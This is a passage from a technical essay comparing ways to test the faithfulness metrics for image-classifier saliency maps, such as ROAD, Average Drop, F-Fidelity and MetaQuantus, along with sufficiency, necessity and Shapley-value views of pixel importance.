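| Pixels the map marks | Complexity | Cosine similarity | Share of score on the shape |
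|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the shape | 0.02 | 1.00 | 100% |
| The outline, a fifth of the shape's pixels | 0.004 | 0.45 | 100% |
| A blob that contains the shape and is 4 times as large | 0.08 | 0.50 | 25% |
| A blob that contains the shape and is 10 times as large | 0.20 | 0.32 | 10% |
| The whole picture | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2% |

If the network recognises shapes by their outlines, the second map is the most faithful. Cosine similarity ranks it below the smaller blob, while relevance mass accuracy gives it the maximum score. For their shapes on textured backgrounds, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a third measure, the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move one map's scores to where the other map has them. A score just outside the shape adds much less to this distance than one in a far corner, whereas cosine similarity treats the two alike. *XAI-TRIS* also uses this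 distance, and notes that it only lightly penalises maps that mark just part of the right area. Changing the measure could therefore change which saliency methods count as good on the shapes, and so which metric ranks first.

The table also suggests why ARCC beat ROAD. ROAD's first step removes 20% of the picture. If the shape covers 2%, removing the most relevant 20% deletes it completely, whether the map marks exactly the shape or the blob ten times as large. Removing the least relevant 80% leaves the shape intact in both cases. So ROAD can hardly distinguish the two maps, although their cosine similarities are 1 and 0.32. ARCC can, because Complexity is 0.02 for the first and 0.20 for the second.

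The collection includes very small shapes to challenge methods that produce coarse blobs, so this must have happened often. ARCC may therefore lead mostly because both it and cosine similarity penalise large maps. A version of ROAD that also removed 1%, 2% and 5% of the picture might have matched it.

Rescaling could also make Complexity and cosine similarity agree without telling us much about faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and some of the other methods give negative scores, and Domeniconi and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. If they mapped the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, a pixel with no effect would end up somewhere in the middle, as in HalfCAM. The map would then have high Complexity and low cosine similarity to the mask, but its ROAD score wouldn't change, because the pixels would stay in the same order. Taking absolute values or dropping the negative scores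 first would avoid this, but the paper doesn't mention either.

Average Drop's last place is easier to believe. A map that marks the whole picture has a perfect Average Drop but a cosine similarity of only 0.14. Masking the picture with a map that marks exactly the shape leaves only the shape on a black background. These networks never saw such backgrounds in training, so their confidence may well fall. Average Drop therefore tends to improve as the map grows beyond the shape, while cosine similarity gets worse. Relevance mass accuracy would also get worse, so Average Drop's last place probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

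Domeniconi and colleagues made the CAMs from an early stage of each network, where the feature maps are sharper but noisier, because they wanted to improve such maps with RefineCAM. Most people make CAMs from the last layer, as in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM++ and Average Drop. Those maps are smoother, and the comparison didn't test how well the metric ranks them.

### Whether the birds confirm the result

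The FunnyBirds score doesn't use cosine similarity, so it provides partly independent evidence. ARCC lost its clear lead over ROAD on the birds, as expected if that lead had come from a shared bias towards small maps. The FunnyBirds score penalises maps that mark too much, but only through one check within Completeness.

ROAD's good result could reflect a flaw it shares with FunnyBirds. ROAD removes pixels and measures the change in output, and most of the FunnyBirds score comes from doing the same with bird parts, so both could be wrong if removal is a poor way to find out what a network uses. But ROAD fills holes from neighbouring pixels, while Hesse and colleagues render the bird again without the parts and train the network on incomplete birds. Because these methods are so different, the agreement between the two scores is some evidence that ROAD's fill doesn't badly distort its results,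 at least on these simple images.

Sharing a reliance on removal does not guarantee a good result, because Average Drop also hides part of the image and came last. Its logic is even very close to that of one of the Completeness checks, which keeps only the important parts and tests whether the classifier gives the same answer. The problem is probably Average Drop's implementation, which blacks out the surrounding area and does not penalize a map for marking too much.

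Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks when they discuss part importance. They measure it by removing one part at a time, which assumes that the network treats each part separately, and they acknowledge that real networks may not. The method fails for the "either" classifier, because removing only a or b has no effect on it. FunnyBirds has a lot of this redundancy. Its 50 species cover only a small share of the 2,592 possible part combinations, so the other four parts still identify a bird about 86% of the time when the tail is missing, and more often when a different part is missing. The network's answer will then usually stay the same. Correctness depends on how much the logit changes, so this redundancy may partly explain the low Correctness scores. Hesse and colleagues also suggest that a map with one score per region may be too simple to describe the model.

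They also doubt that a single number is enough to compare saliency methods, yet the comparison of metrics uses such a number. A third of that number is Contrastivity, which tests whether the map responds to the class in question. ROAD and Average Drop, computed for one class at a time, don't test this directly. A correlation with Correctness alone would have been more informative for judging faithfulness metrics.

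Both collections are also artificial. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) warn that results from synthetic data offer limited guarantees for realistic settings, and Domeniconi and colleagues concede that their pictures lack the variety of natural scenes. Hesse and colleagues tried adding real photographs as backgrounds and texture to the birds' parts, and found that this hardly affected their results because the networks learned to ignore the additions. A more important difference is that the background in a real bird photograph often helps to identify the species.

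### Loose ends in the calculation

It is unclear which type of correlation the published calculation uses, and the choice could affect the result. The text says Pearson, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The chart's caption mentions Pearson at the start but Spearman, which compares only the rankings, at the end.

Domeniconi and colleagues also print an unusual formula for Average Drop, which divides the loss of confidence by the confidence for the masked picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues divided it by the confidence for the original picture, which keeps the result from exceeding 1. With the printed formula, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as 2 instead of 0.67, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.01 counts as 89. This is probably a misprint, because ADCC could otherwise exceed its intended maximum of 1. For example, an Average Drop of 2, a Coherency of 1 and a Complexity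 of 0.5 would give an ADCC of 3/(1 + 2 − 1) = 1.5.

If the paper really used the printed formula, the effect depends on the kind of correlation. For a single picture, the formula gives d/(1 − d), where d is the usual drop. This rises whenever d rises, so a Spearman correlation over single maps would be unaffected. But a few maps that left the network with almost no confidence could dominate a Pearson correlation, and Average Drop might then come last for a reason unrelated to its merits.

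ARCC has a similar gap, because a harmonic mean makes sense only for positive numbers, and ROAD is negative whenever removing the least relevant pixels does more damage than removing the most relevant ones. With the same Coherency and Complexity, a ROAD score of −0.5 would give an ARCC of 3, well above a perfect score. The software presumably prevents this, but how it does so matters because it affects the scores of bad maps, which a metric most needs to detect.

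It is also unclear whether each point in the correlations is one saliency method's average or a single map. With averages, there are only ten points per network, and a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. With single maps, there are plenty of points, but the correlation also depends on differences between pictures. For example, a map that marks everything has a cosine similarity of 0.14 when the shape covers 2% of the picture and 0.28 when it covers 8%, though the map is equally useless in both cases.

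### Deletion and insertion

Domeniconi and colleagues don't describe testing the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. ROAD is related to both metrics, but its result doesn't apply to them because it fills in removed pixels differently, uses only four removal levels and takes the difference between two removal orders.

*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares the two curve-based metrics, deletion and insertion, with pixel masks in a single example. It shows two maps for the same picture of handwritten digits. The classifier gets the right answer from the region marked by either map, but one map is compact and the other also covers areas the classifier clearly doesn't need. The two maps got almost the same deletion and insertion scores. This may be because a map can spread far beyond the digit and still rank the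 digit's pixels first, though one pair of maps can't show how often this happens.

Singh and colleagues' second complaint is less convincing. When several parts of a picture are each enough for the classifier's answer, a map that marks only one of them gets a poor deletion score. They consider the map correct and the score wrong. But the "either" classifier works this way too, and the poor score is appropriate if the aim is to find all the pixels the classifier uses.

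Their remedy is a metric called MSI. Like ARCC, it subtracts a penalty for the share of the picture that the map marks. The threshold for counting a pixel as marked is adjustable, and they recommend the value that gives the highest MSI for the model and dataset. MSI also measures whether the classifier's prediction is accurate, so it is a less direct test of a map that explains a wrong answer.

*AttributionLab* provides better evidence on deletion and insertion. In tests on its hand-built colour-counting network, deletion followed the pixel masks more closely than insertion did. Those masks were certain to be correct, but the network was much simpler than the ones Domeniconi and colleagues trained. Repeating the shapes test with deletion and insertion would need no new networks or pictures, and would allow the first direct comparison with Average Drop and ROAD in that setting.

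Even a metric that does well on the shapes may not identify one best saliency method. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used ROAD to rank eight methods in four cases from two image collections and two networks. The rankings correlated only weakly or moderately with each other. ARCC rankings on ImageNet also vary between networks. Of the ten unrefined methods that Domeniconi and colleagues tested, DeepLift, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image, came first on VGG11 with 0.54 and last on Swin-Tiny with 0.07. DeepLift may describe VGG11 well and Swin-Tiny badly, but we can't confirm this from the scores because ImageNet has no masks of the pixels that each network uses.

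## Saliency maps spoiled on purpose: a known ranking in place of known pixels

Experimenters who don't know which pixels a classifier uses may still know which of two maps is worse, because they can make the worse one themselves. They take a map from an established saliency method and mix in increasing amounts of random noise until little of the original is left. A good metric should rank these versions from least to most spoiled.

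Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, used this test to compare their own metric with three others on images, time series and text.

### Removing only part of what the map marks

F-Fidelity is a modified version of a simple metric called fidelity. The user marks a fixed share of each picture, say the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, and computes two numbers:

removal score = accuracy on whole pictures − accuracy with the marked pixels blackened

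retention score = accuracy on whole pictures − accuracy with only the marked pixels visible

A good map has a high removal score and a low retention score. Both scores are less reliable because they are computed on images with blackened pixels, which are outside the classifier's training distribution.

Zheng and colleagues therefore copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy (train it a little further) on pictures with up to 10% of the pixels blackened at random. These masks are unrelated to the class, so the copy can't infer the class from them, as a model can from the masks in ROAR. To compute the removal score, they blacken a random half of the marked pixels, but never more than 10% of the picture, run the copy on the result, and average over 50 random draws. The retention score works the same way with the unmarked pixels, so the copy never has to classify a few marked pixels on a black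 background.

A CIFAR-100 picture has 1,024 pixels, so F-Fidelity can remove at most 102 at a time. If the map marks 10% of the picture, F-Fidelity removes 51. If it marks half, F-Fidelity removes 102 of the 512 marked pixels instead of 256.

Blackening a random 10% of the pixels lowered the original ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.2% to 41.8%, while the fine-tuned copy stayed at about 73%, as intended. F-Fidelity can use the same copy for every saliency method, whereas ROAR needs new training for each. Comparing two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 4,026 seconds with F-Fidelity and 7,378 with ROAR.

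R-Fidelity, from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues on networks that classify graphs, also removes a random part of the marked pixels, but it has no upper limit and uses the original classifier.

### How the metrics ranked the spoiled maps

The experiment used six versions of each set of maps, with noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Zheng and colleagues scored each version with 5% to 95% of the picture marked, in steps of 5%. They then measured the rank correlation between noise level and score in two ways. For the macro correlation, they summarised each version by the area under its score curve over all 19 sizes. For the micro correlation, they calculated the correlation at each size and averaged the 19 results.

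More noise should lower the removal score, so −1 is a perfect result and a positive number means that the ranking is closer to backwards. These are the results for the removal score with ResNet:

| Maps | Correlation | Plain fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Macro | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Micro | −0.36 | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
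| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Macro | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| | Micro | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.71 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | Macro | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| | Micro | 0.53 | 0.81 | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | Macro | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Micro | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | Macro | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| | Micro | −0.42 | 0.54 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

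F-Fidelity is the best or joint best in every row. Plain fidelity and ROAR ranked the CAM maps on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse order. Both must have scored the noisiest version better than the untouched map, since a correlation above 0.37 is otherwise impossible with six versions. Zheng and colleagues also report that plain fidelity sometimes rates completely random maps above good ones.

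The likely reason is the same one that helped random maps on deletion in the tests by Stassin and colleagues. Noise breaks up the compact region that Grad-CAM marks, and scattered holes in the image may do more damage than a single large one. SmoothGrad-Squared maps are already grainy, so noise changes their texture less, and plain fidelity at least ranked them in the right direction.

If this is correct, it also casts doubt on the retention score results, where all four metrics ranked the spoiled maps almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.98 in every ResNet test. Removing the pixels that a noisy map leaves unmarked also makes scattered holes, which lower accuracy, and the retention score counts lower accuracy against the map. The side effect that reversed the ranking on the removal score would then help to produce the right ranking on the retention score. Plain fidelity's retention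 score resembles Average Drop, since both show the classifier only what the map marks, but its success here shouldn't count for much in Average Drop's favour. The test didn't include Average Drop itself, and it fixed the number of marked pixels, which removed the advantage that Average Drop gives to large maps.

Most of F-Fidelity's advantage seems to come from removing a random part of the marked pixels, since R-Fidelity, which has no fine-tuning, matched it on three of the five sets of maps. This makes sense because random removal leaves scattered holes even when the map marks a solid blob, so smooth and grainy maps get more similar treatment. Fine-tuning mattered most for the CAM maps on CIFAR-100, but even there F-Fidelity's ranking was far from right. A macro correlation of −0.60 can result, for example, from placing the untouched map fourth of six and swapping the two noisiest versions.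 Zheng and colleagues describe the LayerCAM result as superior performance, but it is superior only to the other three metrics' results, and its correlation of −0.26 is not much better than shuffling the maps would give.

The results on text support the idea that fragile classifiers cause the errors. Blackening 10% of the input lowered one text classifier's accuracy by less than three percentage points, and plain fidelity ranked the spoiled explanations of that classifier almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend this simpler metric for classifiers that tolerate missing inputs.

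### Estimating how many pixels matter

Most metrics don't determine how much of a map to treat as marked. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, F-Fidelity can help to determine this. On the additive four-patch classifier, suppose we remove at most one patch and measure confidence instead of accuracy. If the map marks only a, removing it lowers confidence by 0.4. If it marks a and b, removing either one also lowers confidence by 0.4. If it marks a, b and c, the randomly chosen patch is sometimes c, which the classifier doesn't use, so the average drop is only 0.27. With all four patches marked, it is 0.20. The score starts to fall after two patches, which is the number the classifier uses.

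The prediction was tested on coloured handwritten digits that filled 10% to 25% of the picture. The removal score was roughly flat around the size of the digit, with smoother transitions than the theory predicts. But the proof assumes that the map already ranks the pixels correctly, so this result can't be used to find out whether it does.

### When noise is no guide to quality

The known ranking is correct only if the starting map was faithful. Zheng and colleagues start from well-established saliency methods and say that quality naturally decreases with more noise, but noise can improve a bad map. Suppose a map of the additive four-patch classifier ranks the patches c, d, a, b, with the two useless ones first. Its deletion score is 0.70, while a random order averages 0.50, and lower is better. Adding noise moves the score from 0.70 towards 0.50, which is a real improvement, but the spoiling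 test would mark deletion as wrong for reporting it.

There is some reason to trust SmoothGrad-Squared as a starting point, because Hooker and colleagues found it far better than a random order in their ROAR tests, but ROAR is one of the metrics under examination. For the CAM maps on CIFAR-100, we can't tell how much of the poor result comes from the metrics and how much from maps that were not very faithful before they were spoiled. Spoiling the ground-truth maps of a hand-built network, like the one in *AttributionLab*, would remove this doubt.

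A more serious problem is that a metric can detect noise without detecting mistakes. For example, a metric could give the best scores to maps whose neighbouring pixels differ least, without ever running the classifier. It would rank the spoiled versions of a Grad-CAM map perfectly, because each addition of noise makes the map rougher. But it would also give an excellent score to a map that puts a smooth bright spot in the centre of every picture, which was one of the dummy maps that exposed failures in the metrics tested by Stassin and colleagues.

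F-Fidelity does run a classifier, so it isn't as bad as this imaginary metric, but a perfect result on noisy maps doesn't show how it would treat a clean map of the wrong pixels. Shifting a map sideways, or replacing it with the map of a different picture, would spoil it but keep its texture. A metric that ranked these maps correctly would have passed a much harder test.

Zheng and colleagues also compared two untouched methods, Grad-CAM and a plain gradient map. Grad-CAM had better removal and retention scores on Tiny ImageNet (0.229 against 0.202 for removal, 0.055 against 0.105 for retention), and it scored better on both on ImageNet too. They take this as a sign that F-Fidelity works, because Grad-CAM's maps are more focused and the gradient maps noisier. But how focused a map looks only tells us how plausible it is. The gradient maps may be worse, but we can't confirm that from this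 comparison without independent knowledge of what the classifier uses.

### Whether the copy still uses the same pixels

F-Fidelity takes its maps from the original classifier and tests them on the fine-tuned copy. If the two use different pixels, a faithful map of the original can get a poor score.

Suppose the original classifier relies only on patch a, although patch b predicts the class equally well. During fine-tuning, a is sometimes missing, so the copy learns to use b too. A faithful map of the original marks only a, but removing a barely affects the copy. In the hospital example, the original might rely on the printed cross and the copy on both the cross and the tumour. This problem is smaller with F-Fidelity's usual settings, because blackening a scattered 10% of the pixels will rarely hide a whole cross. It would grow if the masks covered larger blocks.

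Zheng and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that random masks treat all classes alike and act as mild regularisation, which smooths the classifier's response to small changes without altering how it separates the classes overall. As evidence, they report that the ResNet copy was 73.1% accurate on whole pictures, against 73.2% for the original. The vision transformer lost more accuracy, falling from 50.3% to 46.9%. They also found that the copy and the original gave the same answer less often as they masked more during fine-tuning, which is one reason for the limit of 10%.

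Equal accuracy doesn't settle the question, since the original and the copy would also be equally accurate in the example with a and b. Agreement on masked pictures doesn't settle it either, because the copy is supposed to correct the many errors the original makes on them, so the two should sometimes disagree.

Their most direct evidence is that Grad-CAM maps from both networks highlight similar regions. But they compared these maps by eye, and Grad-CAM's blurry maps could look alike even if the networks used different details. The comparison also assumes that a saliency map shows what a network uses, which is the claim in question.

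A user can avoid the problem by adopting the fine-tuned network as the classifier and making the maps from it, so that the maps and the test concern the same network. That network may be slightly less accurate, and this approach doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), by the makers of FunnyBirds, applies their fine-tuning on masked images to photographs. Its in-domain single-deletion score is meant to avoid out-of-distribution inputs and ROAR's information leak, and to allow comparisons between different networks. In its ranking of 23 saliency methods on ImageNet models, Integrated Gradients could beat CAM and perturbation methods, although it had done worse than a random order in the ROAR tests by Hooker and colleagues. Both metrics adapt the network to missing pixels, so that step alone doesn't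 make their rankings agree. The sign of a map's scores also mattered more than researchers had assumed, so dropping negative scores before evaluating the map is risky. Like other tests that delete one region at a time, the single-deletion score would fail on the "either" classifier.

### Disturbing the picture or the network

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test metrics by adding noise to the picture or to the network's weights, rather than altering the map directly. Their procedure, MetaQuantus, then makes a new map and scores it again. The score should hardly change after a small disturbance, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, but should get clearly worse after a large one, which changes the class.

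MetaQuantus turns this into four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from a statistical test of whether the scores stay similar after small disturbances and differ after large ones. The third is how often each saliency method keeps its rank after a small disturbance, and the fourth is how often a large disturbance makes the score worse. The final score is the average of the four, and higher is better.

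Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on 206 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-18 and three gradient-based saliency methods. Only two of the metrics measure faithfulness. One of them, pixel-flipping, removes pixels in the map's order, much like deletion.

| Metric | What it measures | MetaQuantus score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | Faithfulness | 0.698 |
| Model parameter randomisation | Change in the map when the weights are scrambled | 0.697 |
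| Sparseness | Concentration of the map | 0.636 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Stability under small changes to the picture | 0.615 |
| Max-sensitivity | Stability under small changes to the picture | 0.610 |
| Random logit | Change in the map for a different class | 0.604 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | Share of the map on the object | 0.580 |
| Complexity | Spread of the map | 0.562 |
| Pointing game | Whether the highest score is on the object | 0.537 |
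| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.480 |

Faithfulness correlation scored slightly lower than a fake metric that returns the same scores whatever the picture, map or network. Hedström and colleagues included the fake metric to check their procedure. It passes both tests for small disturbances and fails both for large ones, so its average is 0.50. After a small disturbance, faithfulness correlation gave a saliency method the same rank as before in about a third of cases, which is what chance would produce with three methods. It uses random sets of pixels, so part of this instability would probably appear even without any disturbance. Pixel-flipping kept the ranks about 71% of the time. On handwritten digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 pictures, its lead in the overall score was smaller, at 0.604 against 0.562.

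A metric whose scores vary slightly at random can't get much more than 0.5 on the first number, however well it works. This is because when a disturbance has no systematic effect, the p-values of the statistical test are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The metric's overall score therefore can't get much above 0.88.

The test with large disturbances also rests on a doubtful assumption. When MetaQuantus scrambles the weights, it makes the map from the scrambled network and tests it on that same network, so the new map may still be accurate. If scrambling turned the additive classifier into one that uses c and d instead of a and b, a faithful map would mark c and d, and its deletion score would still be 0.30. That unchanged score would be correct, but MetaQuantus would count it as a failure. Zheng and colleagues have a better basis for ranking maps in their experiments,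 because they change the map and leave the classifier it describes alone.

Hedström and colleagues say that reliability doesn't imply validity. In their results, for example, Sparseness came third even though it is computed from the map alone, without running the classifier.

### One picture at a time

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, run a simpler version of the test on text classifiers. They pair an explanation from a real method with one that gives each word a random score. A metric's diagnosticity is the probability that it rates the more faithful explanation of a pair higher. They can't be certain that the real explanation is always the more faithful one, but they prove that if the probability of an exception is below ε, their estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than ε. They don't measure ε but assume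 it is small, because real methods use information from the model and random scores do not.

They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each of three text collections and two classifiers. For BERT, a transformer for language, comprehensiveness did best, with an average of 76.7%. It removes the most important words. Sufficiency, which keeps only those words, scored 73.6%. A coin toss would get 50%. The worst metric, which measures only whether removing the single most important word changes the predicted class, scored 8.1%, probably because most pairs tied.

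The best of these metrics failed to rate the real explanation above the random one in almost a quarter of pairs, although text classifiers tolerate missing words fairly well. Zheng and colleagues report nearly perfect correlations for text, which may be because they first averaged each metric over a whole test set, while Chan and colleagues compared explanations of one text at a time. Tomsett and colleagues found the same contrast between averages and single images on CIFAR-10. A perfect macro correlation for F-Fidelity is therefore little evidence that its score for a single map is reliable.

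## Whether there is one right answer for a metric to find

A metric can be wrong only if there is a right answer. Tests with triggers, masks and spoiled maps all depend on one, but "the pixels the classifier uses" has at least three precise meanings. A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier gives the same answer when given only those pixels. A set is necessary if the answer changes when those pixels are removed. A map's scores can also represent amounts, in which case the map is right if they predict how much the output changes when the picture changes.

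### Sufficient and necessary pixels

These meanings can pick out very different parts of a picture. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, describe a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels was sufficient for that label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set was both sufficient and necessary. Shown alone, it raised the confidence to 0.757, and removing it changed the label to "toilet seat". They had to show 82% of the picture to match the original confidence.

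A sufficient set can also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is added. In another example, Kelly and Chockler found a set of pixels that was enough for the classifier to answer "ladybug", also the label for the whole photograph. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the answer to "eft", a young newt.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if the sufficient one stays sufficient whatever else appears in the image. If they didn't overlap, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the output would have to be both high and low. The ladybug set doesn't meet this condition, so on such a classifier, tests of sufficiency and necessity could give high scores to maps with no pixels in common.

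Even "necessary" has more than one definition. Kelly and Chockler require only that removing the pixels changes the label, while *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* requires the output to fall to what the classifier gives without any information. Suppose the additive four-patch classifier assigns its label when the confidence is above 0.6. Removing patch a lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, so a alone is necessary by the looser definition, but only a and b together are necessary by the stricter one.

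The metrics divide up as follows:

| What the map claims | Metrics that test the claim |
|---|---|
| Confidence falls without the marked pixels | Deletion, AOPC in MoRF order, F-Fidelity's removal score |
| The marked pixels alone keep confidence high | Average Drop, insertion, LeRF, F-Fidelity's retention score |
| The scores predict the size of each change | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, Deletion Correlation |

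ROAD, when computed as the difference between LeRF and MoRF, tests the first two claims together. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proposes a similar score, a weighted sum of how far a set of pixels falls short of being sufficient and how far it falls short of being necessary. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the ROAD difference if the weights are equal, both methods use the same fill, and the classifier's confidence stays between its values for the blank picture and the whole picture. A single combined score can't show which of the two claims a map failed.

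### Opposite rankings of the same maps

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, defines two metrics as conflicting, or "rank-non-equivalent", if they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders for at least one model and input.

The proof that such conflicts exist uses a model with four features, which we can treat as patches a, b, c and d. The model's score is 20 for the whole picture. Removing one patch lowers the score by 12 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d. With only two patches left, the score is 1 for a and b, 7 for b and c, 6 for c and d, and 5 for a and d. With one patch or none left, it is 0.

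The table compares three maps of this picture. The scores in the infidelity column come from removing one patch at a time, and those in the next two columns use each map's two highest-scoring patches. Shanklin and colleagues give the results in these three columns. The deletion and insertion scores follow from the same model.

| Map of a, b, c, d | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss with only the top two left (lower is better) | Loss with the top two removed (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
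|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 6.00 | 7.50 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

Each of the first three metrics ranks a different map first, and deletion and insertion rank the maps in opposite orders. Every score is exact and removing a patch has no side effects, so measurement error can't explain the conflict. It comes from patch a, which matters a lot when at least two other patches are visible but adds almost nothing when only b is visible.

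One invented model proves that the metrics aren't interchangeable, but it can't show how often they conflict on photographs. Tomsett et al. and others found that metrics disagree on real networks, which may be because the metrics measure different things or because their measurements are inaccurate.

### What each metric leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues think the main cause is that faithfulness itself is vague. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but it is unclear exactly what a saliency map implies about that behaviour. They show how each of eight metrics makes this precise by writing them all in a common form, which sets out which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements.

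Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores more and more of the top-ranked pixels. It measures the model's confidence in the original class at each step and averages these values using the weights of the trapezoid rule. Deletion and infidelity also take an average, but they differ from insertion in how they alter the picture and how they score the model's responses.

If metrics differ in this way, it is a mistake to look for the most accurate one. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the user must justify each choice by the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice an American lender must send to someone it denies credit, which states the principal reasons for the denial.

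Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use contains an error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

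The purpose of the notice is therefore a reason not to divide the credit equally, but it doesn't provide another rule. Shanklin and colleagues point out that removing one factor at a time fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, just as it fails on the "either" classifier.

Saliency maps also have different purposes. An engineer who wants to stop a classifier from relying on a printed mark needs to find every copy of the mark that could trigger the answer, so deletion is the more useful test. A sufficiency test is better for checking whether the classifier can recognise a bird without its background, though both tests still require choosing what to put in place of the removed pixels.

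### The case for a single right answer

A trained classifier is a fixed function, so once someone has specified the class, the pixels to change and their new values, anyone can find the output by running it. If an engineer asks which of the three pairs in the example lowers the class score most when removed, the answer is c and d regardless of purpose or context, and a map that puts a and b on top is wrong.

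On this view, much of the disagreement comes from metrics that fail to measure what their users want. Fake-CAM gets a nearly perfect Average Drop because it leaves the picture almost intact, but nobody uses that metric to measure how intact the picture is. Deletion scores can depend on how a classifier reacts to grey squares, which few users want to know. Better fills and penalties for large maps can reduce these errors.

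The common form can't identify such errors. Average Drop fits it, with the masked picture as the altered input and the relative loss of confidence as the judgement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that because their form reproduces each metric exactly, the metrics must differ in what they define and not in how well they measure it. But a formula could exactly reproduce the readings of a thermometer that is always two degrees high, and those readings would still be wrong. Shanklin and colleagues do concede that the choice of fill might count as a measurement error in some settings.

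The two positions are compatible, since Shanklin and colleagues accept that a fully specified question has a definite answer. It is still unclear how much of the observed disagreement each one explains. Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that errors can explain much of it, since a better fill alone brought the MoRF and LeRF rankings much closer together.

With an additive classifier, any conflict between deletion and insertion using the same neutral fill would have to be an error, so the test would be cleaner.

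### A pixel that contains only noise

Suppressors, like the patch that showed only the lighting, are a harder case, because knowing exactly how the model works doesn't settle the dispute over them. Suppose every picture has two pixels and belongs to class +1 or class −1. Pixel 1 is the class signal z plus some noise n, and pixel 2 is the noise alone:

pixel 1 = z + n

pixel 2 = n

The best model subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. This gives z, so the model is always right. If the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, pixel 1 alone gives the right class 69% of the time. Pixel 2 alone does no better than chance.

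*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives how much importance removal metrics assign to pixel 2. A pixel is removed by setting its weight in the model to zero, and its importance is the resulting rise in average squared error. With the numbers above, the error rises by 5 for pixel 1, which holds the signal, and by 4 for pixel 2. Pixel 2 therefore gets four fifths as much importance as pixel 1, although it contains no information about the class.

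On some pictures, deletion and insertion both give a better score to the map that ranks pixel 2 first. For example, if a picture of class +1 has a noise value of −1.4, pixel 1 is −0.4 and pixel 2 is −1.4. Setting pixel 2 to its average of 0 changes the output from 1 to −0.4, which is the wrong class, while setting pixel 1 to 0 raises the output to 1.4.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues question what it means to say that this model "uses" pixel 2, because the model's output is statistically independent of that pixel. Across all pictures, knowing the value of pixel 2 doesn't help predict the output.

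Different ways of assigning importance to the pixels in this picture give different answers:

| Question | Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the output change when the pixel's actual value replaces a typical one? | Interventional Shapley values | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| How much does learning the pixel's value change the expected output, averaged over the order of learning? | Conditional Shapley values | 0.45 | 0.55 |
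| Does the pixel rise and fall with the output across all pictures? | Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

Interventional Shapley values fill in a missing pixel with typical values regardless of the other pixel, while conditional Shapley values use only values that fit with the other pixel. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree in general only if the features are independent, and call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed".

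Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values as one between being true to the model and being true to the data, and say that it depends on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to both, but still recommends interventional values in court and conditional ones in a hospital.

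### Should a map mark the noise pixel?

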